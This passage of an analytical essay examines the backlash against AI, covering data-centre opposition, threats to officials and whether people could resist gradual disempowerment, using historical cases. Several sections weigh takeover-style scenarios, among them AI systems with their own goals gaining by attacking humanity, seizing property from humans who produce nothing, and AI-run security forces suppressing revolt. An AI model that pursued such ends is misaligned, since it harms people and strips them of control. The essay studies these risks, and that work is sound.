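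Counts of threats against officials have a different weakness, which is that some events are recorded late. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University recorded 550 threats and acts of harassment against American local officials in 2025, or about 46 a month, over every kind of issue. Its *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) recorded only 15 for March 2026, but the same update added about as many events from earlier months, so the March figure was probably still incomplete. It also predates the worst incidents over data centres.

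Surveys of support for violence are even easier to misread. In a 2022 article, Sean Westwood and three colleagues showed that vague questions and inattentive respondents accounted for most of the support for political violence reported in earlier polls, which ranged from 8 to 40 per cent of Americans. After they corrected for both problems, their median estimate was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in the earlier polls.

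A small amount of careless answering can produce a large error when the true figure is low. Suppose 2 per cent of attentive people approve of attacking data centres, and one respondent in ten clicks "yes" or "no" at random. The survey will then report

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 per cent,

more than three times the true level. The word "attacking" adds to the confusion, because one person may imagine graffiti and another a bomb. And approval is a long way from action. Even 3 per cent of American adults would be about eight million people, nearly all of whom have never attacked anything over AI.

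### Are the opponents people who have lost their jobs?

Measured job losses from AI are still small. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss each month.

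If seven in ten American adults oppose a local data centre, that is about 190 million people. Even if every displaced worker in Goldman's count were among them, they would be only about one opponent in 900. Displaced workers may be more active than other opponents, but they are too few to account for opposition on this scale.

The count could be wrong in either direction. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also leaves out people whom companies never hired. A graduate who wanted to be a designer but waits tables because of AI has lost a career without being laid off or appearing in the unemployment figures. China's examination candidates likewise lost careers they had hoped to enter.

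Opponents themselves talk mainly about concerns other than jobs. In the Soufan Center's year of posts, the main complaints were about electricity and water, while jobs came up as part of a broader unease about AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) names electricity costs and local control as voters' concerns. American electricity costs had risen 42 per cent since 2019, according to a Brookings Institution report from March. Jamil Davis, who canvassed voters in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time.

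People also oppose data centres because of land and pollution. A farming family in Kentucky refused $26 million for part of their farm, and a family in Georgia may be forced to sell their home for a power line that will mostly serve data centres. Mahoney traces much of the national movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a site belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. An organiser told Ruddock that people in rural Texas resented seeing billions go to data centres while their schools closed.

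*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant 2026) reports that support for statewide moratoriums on data centers softened when pollsters asked about companies that would pay for the extra power and reduce local environmental damage. This is the best evidence that many opponents are defending their household budgets and surroundings rather than their jobs, because such commitments should not sway people who object mainly to AI taking jobs. But the questions were hypothetical, and people may trust a real company less than an imaginary one.

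This evidence probably understates fears about work. Towns can vote on a data centre but not on whether a bank replaces its clerks, so some people may vote against data centres because they are angry about jobs. The Soufan Center also searched for discussions of data centres, so it naturally found complaints about power and water and would have missed anyone who blames AI for losing a job but never mentions a data centre. In an earlier analysis, the Soufan Center (2025) found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in these discussions. It suggested that people's beliefs about AI's effect on employment could matter more than the actual effect.

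Young people seem the most likely group to worry about jobs they don't yet have. A Gallup survey of Americans aged 14 to 29 found that excitement about AI had fallen 14 points in a year, to 22 per cent, while anger had risen 9 points, to 31 per cent. In spring 2026, graduating students at three universities booed speakers who praised AI. These reactions fit Turchin's prediction that AI will anger educated people whose careers it blocks, but young people also have other reasons to dislike AI, including its effect on schoolwork and friendships.

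Some parents blame AI for harm to their children. In August 2025 a Californian couple sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. People who fear that AI will cause human extinction are probably a small group, but the man accused of attacking Altman's home expressed that fear in his writings. No report has linked any of the five incidents in the table to someone who had lost a job to AI.

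Opponents of AI are therefore several groups with different aims, and better insulation or quieter cooling would satisfy only some of them. A stronger test of whether displacement drives opposition would compare places with the same electricity prices but different numbers of jobs lost to AI, much as Autor and his colleagues compared places with different exposure to Chinese imports. There may be too few recorded job losses so far for such a comparison to find much.

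### Why the anger reaches local officials

Veilleux-Lepage suggests why anger about a global technology might end up at a councillor's front door. When someone loses a job or a benefit payment because of software, the decision has usually passed through so many companies and officials that nobody seems responsible, a problem similar to the one the weavers faced. People then look for someone or something visible to blame, such as an executive or a building.

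The article also argues that the resulting violence may fall on local officials. Veilleux-Lepage told Newsweek that attackers turn to less protected targets as executives hire more guards, which researchers call a substitution effect. Executives have increased their protection. SpaceX paid Musk's security firm $4 million in 2025, twice what it paid in 2023, according to AlterNet. But the two April attacks don't show substitution, because the shots at Gibson's home came four days before the attack on Altman's. Gibson had also voted for the project, so an attacker angry about it would have had a reason to target Gibson even if executives were unguarded. *Beyond Misuse* presents a theoretical framework and does not claim to predict how often violence will occur.

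### Monitoring and concessions

Governments have responded partly by monitoring critics of AI. Philadelphia police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centres, according to a police document described in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026). SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) reports, citing documents that Wired obtained, that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security are tracking what they call "anti-tech extremism". One New York counterterrorism report warned that widespread AI use might lead to large protests that turn into civil unrest.

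AI companies have taken similar precautions. Several have hired counterterrorism specialists, and Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that Anthropic was building a system to follow activism against AI. Companies have a legitimate reason to look for threats after someone has attacked an executive's home. But the vast majority of critics are peaceful, so a search for posts that criticise data centres will mostly find people who pose no danger.

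Veilleux-Lepage warns that treating opposition as a security threat will probably make violence more likely, because people turn to violence when lawful ways to object seem unavailable. The evidence on excluded ethnic groups gives this some support. Some councils have already stopped taking public comments in person after receiving threats, which protects officials but removes one of the few places where residents could argue with them.

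The industry also tried to influence elections. The political fund Leading the Future and its affiliates spent millions on the 2026 campaigns. The fund's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Ruddock says the spending achieved little.

Opponents of data centres have won more through concessions from governors. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law making large data centres pay the full cost of their power. Republican governors in Ohio and Utah paused incentives and restricted data centres' water use, while Democratic governors in Pennsylvania, Illinois and Maryland proposed new standards or paused incentives. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt permits for data centres. But he lost the election six weeks later to Gina Hinojosa, who had blamed him for the speed of construction.

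A law like Florida's protects residents better than a company's promise to keep bills down. A town can refuse permission before construction but loses most of its leverage afterwards, so the company then has less reason to keep its promise (the usual commitment problem). Laws that set who pays for electricity are also fairly easy to enforce, because regulators already control what utilities charge.

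These concessions deal with electricity, water and tax breaks. They do nothing for people whose work AI has replaced, and might even speed up that replacement if they make voters willing to accept more data centres. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than if the earlier trend had continued, so stopping construction would put people out of work long before it protected any office jobs.

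## Would people resist gradual disempowerment by AI, and could they?

Most people who voted against data centres in November 2026 still had jobs, and their governments still needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when AI systems do most of the work and governments need people much less. People might resist fiercely at that stage and still achieve nothing, so whether they would resist and whether they could succeed are separate questions.

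### The missing revolt

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out collective action. In these scenarios each harm leads to another, as when job losses weaken workers and make further job losses easier. Jedlička argues that harm could instead provoke strikes, laws or riots that slow the technology down. Based on earlier technological upheavals, he thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely, at least "without attempts at significant revolt". He can imagine a movement of "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence to the AI industry, opposing "AI-loyalists", who live off it.

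Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might notice the danger and still fail to stop it. People would have less leverage over the state, and they may also find it harder to act together if AI gives the state great influence over their culture and behaviour. According to Jedlička, the paper mentions open revolt only in passing and assumes that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

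That assumption needs more support, but so does the prediction of revolt. The prediction rests on what Jedlička calls a "cursory review" of history, chiefly the Luddites and the Swing riots. Someone who studied the telephone operators and the handloom weavers instead would conclude that displaced people mostly leave or petition. The machine-breakers' revolts make it likely that some people will turn to violence in a large enough upheaval, but they are weak evidence that those people can change its course. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades.

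Jedlička's more original claim is that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could change society enough to redirect AI's development, possibly before such AI exists. He calls this point the "social singularity". Similarly, customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who act on an expectation act while employers and governments still need them, which avoids the main weakness of late resistance. The opposition to data centres fits this pattern, because few of the opponents had lost a job to AI. But people may also give up if they think an outcome is inevitable, and Jedlička doesn't claim to know when a social singularity would come or where it would lead.

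### Do backlashes ever win?

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that opposition to the printing press and the Luddite revolt both failed because far more people stood to gain from the technology than to lose. In Venice in the 1470s, a monk and scribe named Filippo de Strata urged the Doge to act against the press, but the Doge ignored him. De Strata thought cheap books corrupted the young, and they also threatened his monastery's income from copying. Britain had as many as a million textile workers, but active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, and almost everyone bought cloth. Today, AI that takes work from junior lawyers also lowers legal fees for everyone else.

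The article concedes one large difference, that the people now at risk "form the ruling class". A reader's reply at Transformer argues that lawyers, academics and doctors shape policy, regulation and the news, so they can influence how AI spreads far more than weavers could influence looms or scribes could influence presses.

This reply is probably right about the next few years. Professions can use licensing rules to reserve work for their members, which makes them more like the landed elites who held back railways than like the workers who broke machines. They will therefore probably resist mostly through lawful obstruction. But much of a profession's influence comes from other people's need for its work, so a medical association would have trouble influencing ministers if nobody needed its members.

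The article's claim about winners and losers also depends on the order in which people lose their work. Suppose 20 occupations each contain 5 per cent of voters, and AI replaces one occupation a year. In the first year, 5 per cent of voters lose their work and the other 95 per cent get a cheaper service. The displaced become a majority only in the eleventh year. They could then outvote everyone else, but strikes would have little effect because AI would already be doing most of the work.

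People may expect AI to displace them and join the resistance before it does. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily says many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners", a conclusion he says they draw from the last twenty years of technology. Most people ignored the Luddites, but there may be no such indifferent majority this time, even before most people have lost anything.

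The historical claim that backlashes fail in the long run is still fairly sound. Machine-breakers usually delayed mechanization, but a delay is useful only if people act during it.

### The historical conditions applied to AI

The table applies five conditions from the comparison of eleven groups, and adds whether the losers have a visible opponent to blame.

| Condition | Likely effect of AI on violent conflict | Confidence |
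|---|---|---|
| Speed of loss | More conflict, if automation is fast | Moderate |
| Exit | More conflict | Moderate |
| Compensation | Less conflict, if people can trust it | Low |
| Lawful voice | Less at first, more if people suddenly lose it | Moderate |
| Capacity for force | Less civil war, little change in sabotage | Moderate |
| Visible opponent | Could go either way | Low |

Disempowerment can be gradual, in that no AI system ever seizes control, and still be fast by historical standards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that the Industrial Revolution took decades, which gave people and institutions time to adapt, and that AI could replace workers far more rapidly. The weavers' pay fell by about 5 per cent a year, but if an occupation's pay halved in two years, it would fall by 29 per cent a year. The Swing riots suggest that sudden losses provoke more violence, but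 a very fast change could also leave people too little time to organise.

Displaced workers seem less likely to find other jobs than in most earlier cases. Would-be telephone operators could find office work, but AI that can do most kinds of work would also reach the jobs people moved into. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview, Assadi suggests that people might be upgraded to keep up. Workers can't plan their careers around that yet, and the host, Daniel Filan, doubts that brains would be as easy to improve as AI systems.

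Compensating displaced workers should become easier to afford. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models taxes and payments that make up workers' losses without reducing growth. In this model, AI's productivity determines both how much workers lose and how much there is to tax. But money may not be enough. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why welfare payments have failed to stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populist parties, and notes that work gives people much more than a wage. Japan had this problem with its samurai, who received bonds that replaced part of their income but not their rank.

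Most people in rich democracies can vote, which the weavers couldn't, and so far the opponents of AI have mostly used their votes. The danger is that they lose that voice, because ethnic groups that had recently lost political power were about five times as likely to enter a civil conflict. But disempowerment by AI might not involve a sudden loss of power. Elections could continue while deciding less and less, much as British monarchs still sign laws. People would then have no clear moment to revolt, so violence would be less likely even though they had lost power.

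Governments have often worried that their own soldiers would refuse orders, as cavalry officers at the Curragh did in 1914. The government could not easily have replaced those officers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could permit this kind of disobedience. If they can't, a future rebellion like Satsuma's would have even less chance against the central government than the original did.

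People could still do small-scale damage. Assadi notes in the AXRP interview that insurgents and terrorists have often made conflict damaging for much stronger opponents. Filan adds that richer opponents have more to destroy, but that AI systems might be much better at protecting what they have.

It is hard to predict whether people will have someone to blame. *Blood in the Machine*, a sympathetic history of the Luddites by the journalist Brian Merchant, treats technology as a weapon in a struggle between employers and workers. In Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, he says much the same of AI, having interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs it has disrupted. On that view, workers can identify their opponent as their employer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity, which has no central authority, could lose control through countless local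 decisions to hand tasks to AI, many of them sensible. Both can be true at different stages, because workers may know who introduced the software even if nobody knows who made human work unnecessary. Jedlička adds that the real cause of a layoff matters less than whom the public holds responsible. A company that blames AI for ordinary cost-cutting therefore creates anger at AI too.

Together, these conditions suggest that many people would feel aggrieved, many would oppose the change lawfully and some would turn to sabotage, but a civil war between people and AI is unlikely. This forecast assumes that governments stay strong. A state that was already failing could face much worse, as the Qing did.

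### Where the comparison breaks down

In every earlier case, the economy still needed large numbers of people after the transition. Britain stopped needing handloom weavers, but it needed spinners, miners, dockers and railwaymen, and these workers could stop expensive machinery. Governments also needed them as taxpayers and conscripts. Industrial workers therefore gained leverage as industry grew, although many waited decades for better wages. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) cites a study by Aidt and Jensen, which found that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 after signs of revolutionary threat.

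AI could reverse this relationship. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that people's wages equal what their work produces and that a year-long general strike stops only that work. The last column shows the cost of bringing people's combined income back up to their original total wages of 60.

| Stage | Total output | Made by people | Lost in a general strike | Cost of restoring people's income |
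|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 60% of output | Nothing |
| Partial automation | 200 | 40 | 20% of output | 10% of output |
| Near-full automation | 1,000 | 10 | 1% of output | 5% of output |

At the middle stage, the owners of AI would do better to pay people 10 per cent of output than to lose 20 per cent to a strike. By the last stage, compensation would take a smaller share of output, but a strike would have almost no effect, so people could no longer demand compensation by threatening one. Generosity or law could still protect them.

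The example leaves out groups who stay essential for longer. Technicians who keep power stations running might be able to stop everything, as the dockers could close a coast's ports. But they might use that leverage only for themselves, and it would give owners a strong reason to automate the technicians' jobs next.

Disempowerment by AI would also affect a larger share of people than earlier transitions did. Weavers, slaveholders and samurai were minorities, and other people decided how to treat them. If most of humanity loses its position, few people would be left to take its side or offer it work. Olson's reasoning implies that such a large group would struggle to act together, though its size would help it in elections.

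People would also be divided over whether to resist. The owners of AI systems, their employees and the governments that tax them would have good reasons to defend the new order. A privileged group can recruit far beyond its own members, as the Confederacy did when it raised hundreds of thousands of soldiers who owned no slaves. If machines do the fighting, the group may not need to recruit anyone. But the owners could also lose power. Rome's senators relied on professional soldiers to protect their estates, and in the western empire military rulers eventually replaced the senators.

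The side that gains might be AI systems, which can't currently merge with people through marriage and new titles, as Britain's manufacturers did with its landowners. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, advanced AI systems with their own goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma with humanity. Each side would do better by attacking, whether or not the other attacked, though both would prefer peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides can gain from trade. If the systems remain obedient tools, this problem does not arise, and ordinary people have to bargain with the systems' owners instead.

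### Could the law protect people without leverage?

Barnett's aristocracy argument requires the law to protect people who live off their property and have no other leverage. Robin Hanson made a similar suggestion in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He wrote that living among robots far more capable than we are would be much like choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell there and cares mainly whether the inhabitants obey the law and respect property.

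Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded, gives the most developed defence of this idea. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi points out that the other 49 American states could seize the roughly $1 trillion of private and local property in Alaska, since they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is fear of the consequences. Once one group has lost everything, every other owner wonders who will be next and stops investing. On this argument, AI systems that own property under the same laws as people should have the same fear.

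Assadi cites as evidence War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry and seized farmers' crops. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Civil war and the aftermath of the First World War must account for some of the collapse. The episode is also evidence against Assadi's conclusion, because the Bolsheviks carried out the policy despite these losses and stayed in power. The old landowners did not get their estates back when Lenin allowed private trade again.

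Filan raises a more basic objection in the AXRP interview. Alaskans are productive and could fight, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. AI systems could draw an obvious line between those who produce something and those who produce nothing, and take property only from the second group. Assadi replies that today's best AI systems will become obsolete too, so a rule that useless owners lose their property would threaten any system that expected newer models to overtake it. This is a good reply if AI systems plan for their own obsolescence and care about what they own afterwards, but it fails if they can upgrade themselves indefinitely, or if they have no interests of their own and simply act for a few human owners.

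Another objection is that governments have often taken one class's property without frightening everyone else, as when they abolished slavery, cut samurai incomes in Japan and imposed death duties in Britain. These measures did not cause a general collapse of investment, because other owners could see that they were not the target. Assadi could answer that slaves and stipends were unusual kinds of property, whereas people and AI systems would own the same shares and land. That would make it harder to single out humans, but a government could easily write a tax on owners who do no work.

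One of Assadi's own hard cases is the Cherokees, who had treaties with the United States and had taken up settled farming, as Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged. Andrew Jackson's government removed them to Oklahoma anyway, partly because it could not keep white settlers off their land. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even from the American side, since other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the later wars cost more. He may be right, but the Cherokees still lost their land. A group that depends entirely on the law gets little protection from the fact that breaking it would be unwise.

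He regards the British colonisation of Tasmania as the clearest case in which settlers may have benefited from taking everything. They had vastly superior technology and shared no legal system with the people already living there. He concludes from this that property is safer if many kinds of AI join the human economy slowly than if one very powerful group appears suddenly.

Even a perfect property system would protect only people who have property, and many people own almost nothing beyond their ability to work, which AI would devalue. A reader commenting on Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argued that most people would consider the distribution of wealth unfair even if humans owned all of it, and would try to change it. Other people might then threaten property before any AI system did. Someone living on investments is also more exposed to a single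 theft than a worker, who can earn the money again.

The case of the British aristocracy doesn't settle this question, because aristocrats were still writing the laws during much of their decline. There is much less evidence that groups without leverage are protected. Retired people are the closest example, but they can vote, and nearly everyone else has a personal reason to protect them, since they have parents or expect to retire themselves.

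### Peace, consent and a good outcome

A transition can be peaceful without anyone having agreed to it. The handloom weavers petitioned Parliament against what was happening, but they mostly obeyed the law as they grew poorer. A government with overwhelming means of control might face no violence at all, because everybody knows resistance is hopeless.

Consent is also hard to identify when people give it in small pieces. A hospital lets AI read its scans, a city lets it plan the buses, and a voter asks it which candidate to support. Each choice may be free and reasonable, but nobody has agreed to their combined effect. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes this kind of loss. Approval afterwards is not much better evidence of consent. Jedlička cites a 2026 experiment in which children became attached to simple, speechless robots within days. People who grow up with far more capable companions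 may defend an arrangement they never had the chance to refuse.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over civilisation. People delegate decisions all the time and can take them back, so disempowerment is permanent only if they have no realistic way to recover their influence. Barnett's definition of peace would allow this outcome. Someone who cares only about people's welfare might accept it, at least while the prosperity lasted, but people who could not change the arrangement would have no remedy if it stopped serving them.

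A violent transition can also end fairly well. After Ireland's land conflict, most tenants owned farms, on terms that many landlords had accepted. Judging a transition therefore requires counting deaths, but also asking who could refuse it and how people lived afterwards.

### Using leverage while it lasts

If people's leverage is likely to shrink, the most valuable protections are those they obtain early and can still enforce later. Besides the vote, *Crisis without Collapse* suggests making promises hard to withdraw through constitutional social rights and public payments that rise automatically in a recession. The West Coast dockers lost their guarantee, which shows the danger of relying on a single contract.

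Institutions are not permanent either. Black men in the American South, for example, lost the vote. Rulers can also offer people income instead of power. In the 1880s, Bismarck introduced social insurance for German workers while banning the socialist party that many of them supported. A guaranteed income from AI profits could be a similar bargain, and its recipients would depend on whoever controlled the payments.

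Broad ownership would give people a claim to income that didn't depend on the government's yearly budget. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a universal basic income, which it calls expensive and possibly harmful to productivity, though perhaps necessary if machines take over nearly all work. In one version, a public fund would invest in AI companies and share the returns among the population. Japan's samurai bonds are modest evidence that such a stake could also help prevent violence. But as Millidge's account of the landowners suggests, a fund that bought only today's large companies might miss the new firms that mattered. A legal right to a share of every firm's profits, including those of future firms, would avoid this problem, but only if the state were willing to collect that share.

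There is better historical evidence that slower change reduces violence. It gives people time to retrain or retire, as the West Coast dockers were able to do. China's examination candidates lost that chance. But in Powell's model, a group can lose everything in a slow decline without fighting, so slowing AI down could make disempowerment more peaceful but no less complete, unless people use the extra time to secure something lasting.

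Slowing down alone may also hurt a country. Millidge notes that the countries where aristocrats kept the most control tended to stay poor, and that industrial rivals outcompeted them. This is only a correlation, and poverty may have helped aristocrats keep control, but it still gives governments a reason to want an agreement with their competitors before they accept a long delay.

Among ways to prevent violence, working channels of protest have the most direct evidence. Germann and Sambanis found that exclusion from government roughly tripled the yearly risk that a peaceful movement for self-rule would turn violent. Jedlička expects the European Union to absorb the shock of job losses better than the United States because it has stronger workers' rights and social security. France's Yellow Vest protests are a reason to doubt that such protections are enough, especially for people who trust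 neither parties nor unions. Protest also has to be able to change something, and the weavers' petitions never changed anything.

Governments could preserve some of their citizens' leverage by keeping people in jobs where a refusal matters. Soldiers, police officers, judges and tax officials have sometimes stopped a government by refusing to carry out its orders. Replacing them all with AI would save money and might reduce ordinary mistakes, but it would also remove one of the few checks that don't depend on how much people produce. Governments would have to decide to keep them early, because a government that no longer needs its officials' consent has little reason to bring them back.
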